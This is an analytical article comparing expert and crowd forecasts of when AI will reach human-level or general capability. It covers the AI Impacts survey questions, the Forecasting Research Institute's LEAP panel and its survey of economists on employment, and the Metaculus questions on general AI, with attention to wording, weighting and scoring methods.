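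The first row differs from the second in several ways. When Adamczewski keeps the two questions apart, his method gives almost the same 50% years as the original, so nearly all of the 26-year move from 2047 to 2073 must come from adding the FAOL answers. Switching from mean to median affects the forecast further from the middle, where it makes the climb steeper. His combined forecast takes 55 years to go from 20% to 80%, compared with 79 years for HLMI alone under the original method, even though it mixes two questions on which people disagree.

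Changing the type of curve makes almost no difference to the numbers, even though it is one of the changes he is most confident about.

The combined date also depends on how the two questions are weighted. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question as the FAOL question, and Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers so that each question counted for half. If he had pooled all the answers without resampling, the combined date would have been closer to 2047.

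His most confident recommendation is that the chart should show how much researchers disagree, which the usual band around the average doesn't do. For 2048, the middle half of his combined forecasts runs from a 1% to a 60% chance. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

### Why occupations come so much later than tasks

The FAOL answers strongly affect the combined date, but both their order relative to the HLMI answers and the gap between the two are odd. According to the LessWrong post, Katja Grace meant "task" to be broad enough for a whole occupation to count as one complicated task. HLMI would then be at least as hard to reach as FAOL and should arrive no earlier, yet respondents in 2023 put it 69 years earlier. No individual respondent gave contradictory answers, because each person answered only one of the two questions.

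Confusion alone is a weak explanation for the gap between researchers' forecasts for tasks and for occupations. Researchers clearly lack firm views, since changing the form of the question moves their HLMI date by 17 years. But the gap between tasks and occupations is four times as large, and it has been in the same direction in every survey round, which random confusion would not produce.

The instructions differ too. Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption, so FAOL respondents could allow for a war or a ban on AI research. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, respondents gave it a 50% chance by 2047 with that assumption, but less than 20% without it. For the missing condition to explain this gap, they would have to see more than a 60% chance that some disruption stops the event from happening by 2047. The LessWrong post points out that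 COVID did not delay AI by decades, and its author doubts that most people read the wording closely enough to notice the missing condition.

A third possibility is that people read the FAOL question as being about adoption. The questionnaire that AI Impacts (2022) used asks how likely it is that full automation of labor "will happen", which sounds more like an event in the economy than a technical threshold. Respondents who read it that way would be predicting more than half a century in which machines could do every job better and more cheaply while firms kept hiring people. Some may believe that, but the dates for single occupations suggest that this reading does not explain the whole gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates. Respondents thought that surgeons and AI researchers would become replaceable later than the HLMI date, and they gave those answers before they reached the words "full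 automation of labor", so part of the gap appears as soon as people think about an occupation.

The forecast for AI researchers also counts against the idea that people pictured only mental work when they read "task" but included physical work when they read "occupation". AI research is a desk job, yet respondents expected it to be automated after machines can do "every task".

The order of the questions probably contributes. Before the HLMI question, people estimated dates for four of the 39 tasks, most of which they expected fairly soon. Before the FAOL question, they estimated dates for four occupations and for a job they chose themselves as likely to be among the last automated. They most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by jobs in science. After dating the hardest job they could think of, they couldn't sensibly give an earlier date for all jobs. HLMI respondents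 weren't prompted to think of the hardest task, so as a group they dated HLMI before one of the 39 tasks, solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics. If so, the FAOL answers may be the more carefully considered ones, even though their dates are so far in the future.

The former employee's best guess is that people take a "task" to be narrow and well specified, whereas an occupation also includes vague, unwritten responsibilities. This fits another result from the survey, in which Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human level their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. Extending each person's answer in a straight line gives a median of 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. Researchers who read "every task" may have been thinking of the abilities their field measures.

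So the two questions probably measure different things, though AI Impacts wrote them to measure nearly the same thing. One guess is that "every task" prompts a forecast about separable skills, and "all occupations" a forecast about whole jobs. The LessWrong post suggests asking the same people both questions, to see whether they still give different dates when the questions appear side by side. It also suggests checking whether people who happened to get harder example tasks gave later dates for HLMI, which the existing data would be enough to show.

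The gap is smaller for the near future. In 2023 the group gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, a difference of ten years instead of 69.

### One date or two

Adamczewski argues for merging the questions because he thinks readers will remember only one number whatever AI Impacts does, and giving two lets them pick the one they like. He looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint of the survey. Of the seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. That is a small sample, but other examples are easy to find. In October 2025, the business news site PYMNTS ran an article headlined *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. The headline leaves out the later date, 2116. The article includes it, but explains it as a lag between technical feasibility and social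 change, which the question's wording rules out. Even AI Impacts led its own summary of the 2022 round with 2059 for HLMI, though it stated that the figure left out the answers on FAOL.

He also has a point about consistency, since AI Impacts already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which are 17 years apart. If different wording is a reason to keep answers separate, AI Impacts should publish four dates.

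The comparison holds only up to a point. The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms ask about the same event under the same definition, so any difference between them is an error, and averaging may cancel part of it. If "every task" and "all occupations" mean different things to respondents, 2073 falls between the dates for two different events and forecasts neither. Merging would also make the HLMI series less stable, because the FAOL date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023. The former employee reads 2116 as "maybe never" because it is so far beyond what the survey can measure, and averaging that with 2047 does not produce a useful year.

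Printing both dates with the wording of each question would address selective citation and keep information that the merged date of 2073 leaves out. For readers interested in intellectual work, the separate dates suggest that researchers expect machines to master the individual skills of a desk job long before they can take over the whole job.

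## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

When AI Impacts' HLMI date moved from 2047 to 2042, nobody could tell how much of the shift came from researchers changing their minds and how much from different researchers responding. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, mostly avoids this problem by surveying the same people every month. In spring 2026, the panel also answered a question about AGI that relates more closely to intellectual work than any AI Impacts question.

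### Who is on the panel

AI Impacts looks for typical published researchers. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) wanted the experts policymakers would be most inclined to consult, so they listed prominent people in four fields. Their computer scientists are highly cited researchers and people who wrote top-rated conference papers. For industry, they looked for people who had worked on leading models or at AI companies that had raised a lot of money. They also added people from *TIME* magazine's lists of influential people in AI and let invitees recommend others.

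The panel had 339 experts at launch, whom the Forecasting Research Institute describes as follows:

| Group | Experts | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 119 | Staff of organisations such as Brookings, RAND and Epoch AI |
| Computer science | 76 | 41 are professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions |
| Industry | 76 | 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economics | 68 | 54 are professors |

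Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2% of a US intelligence research agency's tournament on forecasting world politics, so little of their track record concerns technology.

People on the lists were even less likely to take part than those whom AI Impacts invites. Murphy and colleagues report that about 7% of the 4,013 people on the expanded lists had completed at least one survey, and only 3.5% of those on the industry list. This is unsurprising because joining means months of surveys that take the median expert 44 minutes each, while AI Impacts asks for one 15-minute survey. Murphy and colleagues give more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups, and report that this doesn't change their main conclusions. Like AI Impacts, they can't correct for differences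 of opinion between people who took part and people who didn't.

The institute found almost no difference in how fast its four groups of experts expect AI to progress, although economists have a reputation for doubting fast progress and company staff for expecting it. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 were statistically significant, and about 20 would be expected by chance. This doesn't settle whether people at the leading AI companies expect faster progress than everyone else, because only about a quarter of the industry group works for one of the five companies in the table.

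Murphy and colleagues found that differences between experts account for 51% of the total spread in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other 49%.

### Paying people to say what they believe

Unlike AI Impacts, the institute rewards accuracy as well as participation. It uses a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which people do best, on average, by reporting their true belief. One such rule penalises a forecaster by the squared gap between her forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected penalty of 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%.

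Forecasters can be paid under the scoring rule only after a question resolves, and they won't wait until 2050. Murphy and colleagues therefore mix questions that resolve within months with questions about the distant future. They hope to learn whether forecasters who are right about the short-term questions hold different views from the others on the long-term ones, which would give some reason to prefer one long-range forecast to another.

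Panelists also write down their reasons, which came to 1.7 million words in the first three waves, more than 600,000 of them from experts and superforecasters. The institute supplies background facts with each question, which saves panelists from looking them up but can also influence their forecasts. For one question in 2025, the institute told panelists that generative AI assisted 2% of American work hours, a figure from an early version of an economics paper. The figure in a later version was about 4%. The median expert forecast was 18% by 2030, and it might have been higher if panelists had seen the later figure.

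Not every panelist answers every monthly survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), on AI in science, includes responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Later waves covered AI research, robotics, the economy and security. Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, appears to be the latest with published results.

### The same people nine months apart

In Wave 1, in summer 2025, the institute asked how large an impact AI would have on society by 2040. Panelists divided 100% among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, forecaster Nate Silver's ranking of technologies. Credit cards are at level 7 (technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (of the century), agriculture at level 9 (of the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10.

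The institute repeated the question in Wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. These are the average levels they expected, with those of the public for comparison:

| Group | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
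| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

New members can't explain the rise, because none of the 264 participants were new. The panel data also show how individuals changed their forecasts, which two separate surveys would have hidden. About a quarter of participants changed their forecast by more than a whole level, with 15% raising it and 11% lowering it. Most of these large changes cancelled out in the overall increase of 0.20.

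Surveying the same panel repeatedly introduces its own biases. The 264 respondents are about two thirds of the experts and superforecasters at launch, and those who stopped answering may have been the ones who found the subject overblown. Panelists can also read the published results. Superforecasters were 0.36 of a level below the experts in Wave 1 but only 0.17 below them in Wave 8. Both groups may have reacted to the same news, or the superforecasters may have moved towards the experts after reading their answers.

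The repeated question was about impact, so the answers don't show whether any panelist changed their date for AGI. To measure that, the institute will have to repeat a question it asked the panel in Wave 8.

### An even chance by 2050, if it happens at all

The AGI question had two parts. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they would expect this, if it happens. AGI here means a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

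- In every primarily non-physical occupation, across all sectors, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, meaning one who is better than nine in ten of her colleagues. It has to do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job, measured against how people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

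For the structural engineer, this means an AI that is better than nearly all engineers at nine tenths of her calculations, drawings and reports. It doesn't have to climb into the roof, and it may cost several times her fee, whereas HLMI would have to do the climbing too and charge less than she does. The LEAP definition is demanding because it covers "every" desk job, so a single one that AI can't master is enough to postpone AGI. A system that a company keeps to itself doesn't count.

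The institute's short version of this definition, in a footnote to its post, instead describes AGI as outperforming "top human performance" on "the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Beating the best person alive is much harder than beating the 90th percentile.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of panelists will recognise AGI before 2100. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

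A heading in the institute's post gives a "median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which sounds like an even chance of AGI by that year. But the 2050 date is conditional. It leaves aside the 20% chance that the panel never recognises AGI this century, and multiplying by 0.8 puts that chance back:

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI comes before 2100 | Chance by then, overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |
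| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. The conditional chance is 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so linear interpolation puts the unconditional median halfway between those years, in 2057 or 2058. For superforecasters, the same multiplication gives about a 40% chance by 2047.

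These figures are approximate because the two medians can come from different people. Suppose three experts give AGI an 80%, 60% and 95% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 20%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own overall chances for 2050 are 16%, 30% and about 86%, with a median of 30%. Only the individual answers would show the size and direction of the error in the real data.

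A date in the later 2050s is strangely late compared with AI Impacts' 2042 date for HLMI. The published researchers in that survey answered more than a year earlier, and HLMI is in most respects the harder event. Part of the gap may come from AI Impacts' instruction to assume that science continues undisturbed, or from the different ways of combining answers. The word "occupation" may also matter, since the same researchers gave 2098 for the automation of all occupations. LEAP's definition mentions both occupations and tasks, and its date falls between AI Impacts' two dates. The institute could test these explanations by asking its own panel the HLMI question.

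The panel expected AI adoption to cause little disruption in the near term. In 2025, the median expert forecast that American white-collar employment would grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the past trend continued. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, even assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert still forecast economic growth in rich countries of only 5% a year in 2050, up from about 2% now.

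### When panelists forecast their own votes

No obvious authority can settle a question about AGI, and the institute can't score forecasters without an outcome. It therefore lets a group of people decide, which forecasting researchers call *intersubjective resolution*. This method makes almost any question scoreable, but forecasters then have to predict how the judges will decide as well as what will happen. In its 2022 tournament, the institute had left a similar decision to one person, the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

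The institute had trouble with this in Wave 1, when it described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress through 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow.

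The first version of the report turned this into a 23% chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that nobody had given a probability. A forecast of a candidate's vote share doesn't show how sure the forecaster is that she will win. Someone who expects her to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure of it.

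The fullest account of the error comes from titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post by a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum. It separates three questions:

- How likely is rapid progress by 2030?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The institute had asked panelists to forecast the share of votes, described it in a footnote as the chance of a panel verdict, and reported it in the main text as the chance of rapid progress. These three quantities can differ widely. In an example close to titotal's, a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 85% of her colleagues to vote "rapid" if it happens and 20% to do so if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the vote share is then 0.23 × 85% plus 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%.

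The published figure is consistent with very different beliefs about how likely rapid progress is. A panelist who answered 23% and held the same view of her colleagues would give rapid progress only about a 5% chance. If she instead expected half of them to vote "rapid" when it had happened and one in twenty when it hadn't, the same answer would imply a chance of about 40%. Some panelists surely skipped this arithmetic and gave their own probability, as one superforecaster, David Mathers, later said he had done.

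By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report and its launch post, which now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Copies of the paper are still online with the original wording, "a 23% chance", which is easier to quote.

The researchers defended the question. They said that they need outcomes they can score, that they trust the panel's collective judgment more than any one member's, and that the error is minor because the report's main findings rest on many other questions. The last point is fair, and titotal accepts it. But few of the report's 18 questions were about AI progress as a whole, so this was the one many readers cared about most. The remedy titotal proposes would take the institute little effort. It would ask people for their own probability, which can't be scored, and then ask a separate, scorable question about the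 panel.

Bouchard also objected to the slow scenario, in which AI can already do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots load the dishwasher in some homes. With that as the lowest option, respondents may shift all their expectations upwards. One of the report's authors replied that panelists could also choose "slow" for anything slower than the scenario, and that some of them thought it had already arrived. Neither argument shows how large the effect was. To measure it, the institute would have to give some panelists a version with a slower bottom scenario and compare the answers.

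The Wave 8 question on AGI avoids the mistake over shares because panelists gave a true probability. But it is the probability that a majority of the panel will agree AGI has arrived, which may differ from the probability that it has. A panelist who expects AGI in 2045, followed by five years of argument about whether it has arrived, should answer 2050. Another might expect colleagues to be too impressed by a clever product and declare AGI too early. The written reasons could show how many panelists thought this way, but the headline date can't. No one knows whether the panel will still exist in 2050, or who would be on it.

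### A forecast with a deadline

Wave 8 also included a question that will be resolved by test results instead of a vote. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures software tasks by how long they take a human expert. A model's 80% *time horizon* is the length of task it completes successfully 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

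On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's forecast for December and 18 minutes below the experts'. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that he predicted six hours by the end of 2026 as a member of the panel, and on 24 October he thought this was on track. He also found that AI had progressed faster in mathematics than the panel forecast.

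The measurements have become less precise as the models have improved. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the models were succeeding at so many of the available tasks that the results had begun to depend on how analysts fitted their curves. Correcting one mistake lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. An error of that size in the Mythos result would be more than half an hour, larger than the gap between the public's forecast and the superforecasters'.

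METR has since changed the test, and it published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving exponentially at some kinds of work but were weaker at tasks that called for judgment. METR's staff asked the models to design new tests for AI systems and found none of the designs useful. LEAP's definition of AGI covers 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk job, and many of those tasks are more like designing a test than fixing a program. An expert can therefore underestimate AI progress in software and still be right that AGI is decades away.

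The panel's date for the next step on the same benchmark is harder to defend. The median expert gave an even chance that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Experts expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the rest of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months. Growing from 3.4 to eight hours takes only slightly more than one further doubling, yet they allowed at least three years for it. Newsroom America puts the doubling time on METR's original chart at four months. At that pace, a model would have gone from the Mythos result to eight hours in about half a year. Even at the slower pace implied by Todd's forecast, a model would get there in the spring of 2027.

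## The survey of economists on AI and employment

The LEAP panel's AGI date is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, not of how it will affect employment. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked the same respondents about both. Economists gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, yet they expected the share of American adults in the labor force to fall by less than two percentage points.

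### Who answered

The institute behind LEAP ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026.

| Group | Final sample | How the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | Papers on AI, growth or technology; conference programmes; top-100 economics departments; lists of Nobel laureates and other well-known economists |
| AI specialists | 52 | 27 from companies that build or apply leading models, 25 from American think tanks |
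| Superforecasters | 38 | The researchers' existing contacts |
| Public | 401 | An online platform for recruiting survey participants |

The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 (3%) finished it, compared with 15% for the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The researchers then removed 26 who didn't meet their criteria.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper with the same title, describes the group as 69 "leading economists". Only two came from the list of well-known names, and 63% had never published in one of the top five economics journals. About 60% were based in Europe, though every question was about the United States. Karger and colleagues therefore gave more weight to North Americans and to people with long experience. They report that this hardly changes their results,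 but it lowers one of the most quoted ones, the economists' labor force forecast for 2050 under rapid AI progress, from 58% to 55%.

### Forecasts within three scenarios

Respondents read LEAP's descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person up to five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms programmers, paralegals and clerks, and robots can work in any home or factory. For an ability to count, AI must be as cheap and reliable as a person, but it doesn't have to be in use.

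For each scenario, respondents first gave the probability that a panel of experts would choose it most often as the best match for reality. This wording avoids LEAP's confusion between a probability and a share of votes, but respondents were still predicting a panel's verdict. They then forecast each economic outcome four times, once overall and once under each of the three scenarios.

The main measure of employment is the *labor force participation rate*, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. It stood at 62.6% in January 2025. These are the groups' average probabilities and median forecasts, with participation in whole percentages:

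| Group | Slow / moderate / rapid | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39 / 47 / 14% | 61% | 59% | 58% | 55% |
| AI specialists | 38 / 46 / 16% | 61% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 45 / 42 / 13% | 62% | 59% | 58% | 55% |
| Public | 41 / 41 / 18% | 62% | 61% | 60% | 58% |

The economists' exact figure for 2030 under rapid progress is 59.3%. (The institute's summary has 59.1%, which leaves out people with incomplete answers.)

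Participation alone understates job losses, because someone who loses a job and looks for another is still in the labor force. Economists expected unemployment of 5% in 2030 under slow progress and 6% under rapid progress. Combined with their participation forecasts of 61.5% and 59.3%, these rates imply that about 58.4% of adults would have a job under slow progress and 55.7% under rapid progress, a difference of roughly seven million people.

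Karger and colleagues attribute about ten million lost jobs by 2050 to rapid AI progress. They subtract the labor force participation rate that economists forecast under rapid progress (55%) from the rate under slow progress (59.2%), apply the 4.2-point difference to about 270 million adults, and round down. This calculation counts people who leave the labor force rather than lost jobs, and it assumes that AI has no effect on participation in the slow scenario.

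These losses are modest compared with talk of mass unemployment, but the economists' overall forecast for labor force participation in 2050 is still four percentage points below the Congressional Budget Office's projection of about 62.2%.

The forecasts for office work are harder to reconcile with the scenarios. Economists expected white-collar jobs to grow from 20.4% of the labor force in 2025 to 22% in 2050, and to stay at 20% to 21% in the rapid-progress scenario, in which AI outperforms all paralegals and clerks. In that scenario, AI specialists expected the share to fall to 18%, and superforecasters expected it to fall to 16%. The category is a rough guide to intellectual work because it counts everyone employed in information, finance and business services, including a bank's cleaners, but leaves out state school teachers.

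Economists expected larger effects on the distribution of income and wealth. Under rapid AI progress, they expected economic growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, compared with 2.5% in their overall forecast. AI specialists expected 5.3%. Economists also expected workers' share of output to fall from 55% to 45% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth, up from 71% in 2023.

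### Whether people disagree about AI or about its effects

Two economists can give different job forecasts because they disagree about how good AI will get or about what effect capable AI will have on jobs. Cunningham argued in 2025 that the first disagreement matters more. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the *variance* of the forecasts (the average squared distance from the mean) into parts with different causes.

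Suppose two economists both expect 61% participation in 2030 unless AI progress is rapid. The first gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects 59% if it happens. The second gives it a 30% chance and expects 51%.

- **Disagreement about AI.** Give both economists the same forecast for rapid progress, the group's average of 53%. (The second economist counts three times as much in that average, because she thinks the scenario three times as likely.) The first now expects 60.2% overall, which is 61 minus a tenth of eight points, and the second expects 58.6%. Each is 0.8 points from the midpoint, and 0.8 squared is 0.64.
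- **Disagreement about effects.** Now assume that rapid progress has happened. The two forecasts, 59% and 51%, are six points and two points from the average. Their squares are 36 and 4, which average 12 with the same weights. The two economists together give rapid progress a 20% chance, so this part comes to 0.2 × 12 = 2.4.

In this example, disagreement about effects is nearly four times as large. The rest of the variance is each person's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen and what it will bring. The real answers from economists are far more lopsided:

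| Forecast | Own uncertainty | Disagreement about effects | Disagreement about AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation, 2030 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Participation, 2050 | 60% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Growth, 2030 | 84% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Growth, 2050 | 80% | 19% | 0.3% |

Economists disagree about how fast AI will progress. The middle half gave the slow scenario anything from a 17% to a 60% chance. But this hardly affects their job forecasts, because most expect similar employment whichever scenario happens. If rapid progress lowers participation by only two points, raising its probability from 10% to 20% lowers the overall forecast by 0.2 points. The disagreement would matter far more if respondents thought rapid progress would halve employment. When LEAP's economists answered the same questions in February 2026, their median probability for rapid progress was 20%, twice as high as in this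 survey, yet their economic forecasts were much the same.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may disagree about AI even within a single scenario. The "rapid" scenario covers both AI that barely meets the description and AI that far exceeds it, and it combines progress in software and robotics. They think this disagreement has little effect, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in software than in robotics.

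The 2050 result has a more serious weakness. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, so two economists can agree on a scenario and still expect very different AI twenty years later. The calculation counts this difference as disagreement about AI's effects. About four fifths of the 40% in the table comes from the scenarios with slow or moderate progress up to 2030, which leave the most room for different views about later AI. The decomposition is therefore decent evidence against Cunningham's claim for 2030 but weak evidence against it for 2050.

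### Why very capable AI might cost few jobs by 2030

Part of the explanation is that the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, while the employment questions concern the beginning of that year. A respondent could expect rapid progress to cause mass layoffs and still forecast high participation, because the layoffs would come after the date in the question.

Economists most often cited slow adoption as the reason for modest economic effects. They pointed to the long lags in adopting electricity, cars and personal computers. Firms have to reorganise their work, and power stations and data centres have to be built. Economists expected generative AI to assist with 10% of American work hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024. They expected 24% under rapid progress, a scenario in which AI outperforms every freelance programmer.

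Many also expected new work to replace the old. If AI makes a structural engineer's calculations almost free, more owners may have their buildings checked, and the engineer may spend her days on site visits and advice. The economists' policy preferences fit this view, since 72% supported retraining for displaced workers and only 14% a government job guarantee.

Regulation and a preference for human workers could protect other jobs. Economists were most likely to predict growth in occupations such as personal care and health, where people want a human present. One economist thought that regulation and demand for human doctors would keep many people employed until 2050 if progress was slow or moderate. If progress was rapid, they expected only a few people to still work in the traditional sense.

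Working hours could also collapse while participation barely moved, because one hour of paid work a week is enough to count as employed.

The main objection is that economists are extrapolating from milder technologies. Electric motors and computers each took over a limited range of tasks, and people moved to tasks that the machines couldn't do. In the rapid scenario, AI and robots could do most of the new tasks as well. Karger and colleagues concede that respondents may have relied too heavily on the historical data displayed prominently beside each question. Karger and colleagues could measure this effect by hiding the data from a random half of respondents.

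This objection is much stronger for 2050 than for 2030. Building power stations, rewriting laws and reorganising firms takes years even with very capable AI, so a lag of a few years is plausible. It is less plausible that slow adoption would still protect most jobs twenty years after AI had overtaken people at most tasks. A forecast of 55% participation by 2050 therefore has to depend mainly on new tasks and lasting demand for human workers.

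Some respondents seem to share this doubt. Among economists who expected growth of at least 5% a year by 2030 under rapid progress, the median forecast for participation in 2050 was 47%, compared with 58% among the others. Among superforecasters, the medians were 30% and 59%, though only ten expected growth that high. One superforecaster's central forecast for 2050 was zero. The overall superforecaster median of 55% therefore combines forecasts from two groups with very different views of how AI affects work.

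Evidence from the job market doesn't yet favour either side. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes a press report that most economists still see little sign of AI disrupting employment but have begun to take the possibility seriously. Karger and colleagues cite an American study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it wasn't clearly connected to whether their employers had adopted AI.

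## Metaculus and its moving date for general AI

Metaculus is a forecasting website founded by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin. Anyone who opens an account can make forecasts there, whereas researchers picked the economists and the LEAP experts from lists. About 1,900 people have used Metaculus to predict when the first general AI system will appear. Around July 2026, it showed an even chance that such a system would appear by November 2030. About a month earlier, the date had been February 2033.

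### How the site combines and scores forecasts

Forecasters answer a "when" question with a probability distribution over dates, which they can change or withdraw until the question closes. Metaculus combines the current forecasts into a "community prediction" and displays its median and its middle half, from the 25th to the 75th percentile. It excludes bots' forecasts unless a user asks for them.

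Newer forecasts count for much more than old ones. Metaculus ranks the forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. If 1,800 people have standing forecasts, the newest 100 carry about 70% of the weight and the newest 200 more than 90%. This prevents abandoned forecasts from keeping the date from moving, but it also means that about 200 people largely determine a date displayed with a count of 1,800 forecasters.

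Metaculus forecasters compete for places on leaderboards and, in tournaments, for prizes, rather than staking money as they would on a prediction market. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that all scores start from the logarithm of the probability a person gave to what happened. Like LEAP's rule, this is a proper scoring rule, and it penalizes overconfidence heavily. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the logarithm if the event happens and subtracts 2.3 if it doesn't.

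Forecasters learn the most from being scored when the answer comes soon. Someone who predicts next month's oil price learns within weeks whether she was too confident, and after a hundred such questions her record shows how good she is. No one has received a final score on either of Metaculus's two main questions about general AI.

Forecasters get almost no reward for working hard on these two questions, because even a perfect forecast would earn very few points. Metaculus averages a score over the whole time from a question's opening to its scheduled close, and if the question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero. (Otherwise people could gain by giving extreme forecasts at first and more cautious ones later.) The easier question opened in January 2020 and is scheduled to close in January 2200. Suppose it resolves in September 2027. A forecaster who had held the best possible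 forecast, worth 183 points, since the first day would be scored for less than eight of the 180 years and get about 8 points. The median score on questions about dates and numbers is 14. Someone who made the same forecast a year before the question resolved would get one point.

### What would count as general AI

The easier question appears under the username Anthony. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, its original version, called the system simply AGI, and the site later renamed it "weakly general". A single system has to:

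- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges who exchange text with it can't tell it from a person;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, short sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
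- learn the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The harder question, on the first "general" system, opened in August 2020. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, an article from 2023, summarises its demands. In full, the system has to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it;
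- control a robot that can assemble a model car from instructions (a 1:8 scale Ferrari, though The Decoder describes it as a car);
- answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of a large multiple-choice exam, and 90% on average;
- solve 90% of a set of job-interview programming problems at the first attempt.

Both questions require a unified system that can, for instance, explain its own answers, so a bundle of specialised programs doesn't count. Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, has a copy of the harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which can be settled in three ways. Someone can demonstrate the system, its developers can confidently and credibly announce that it meets the criteria, or the question's author and two AI experts of his choice can decide by majority vote.

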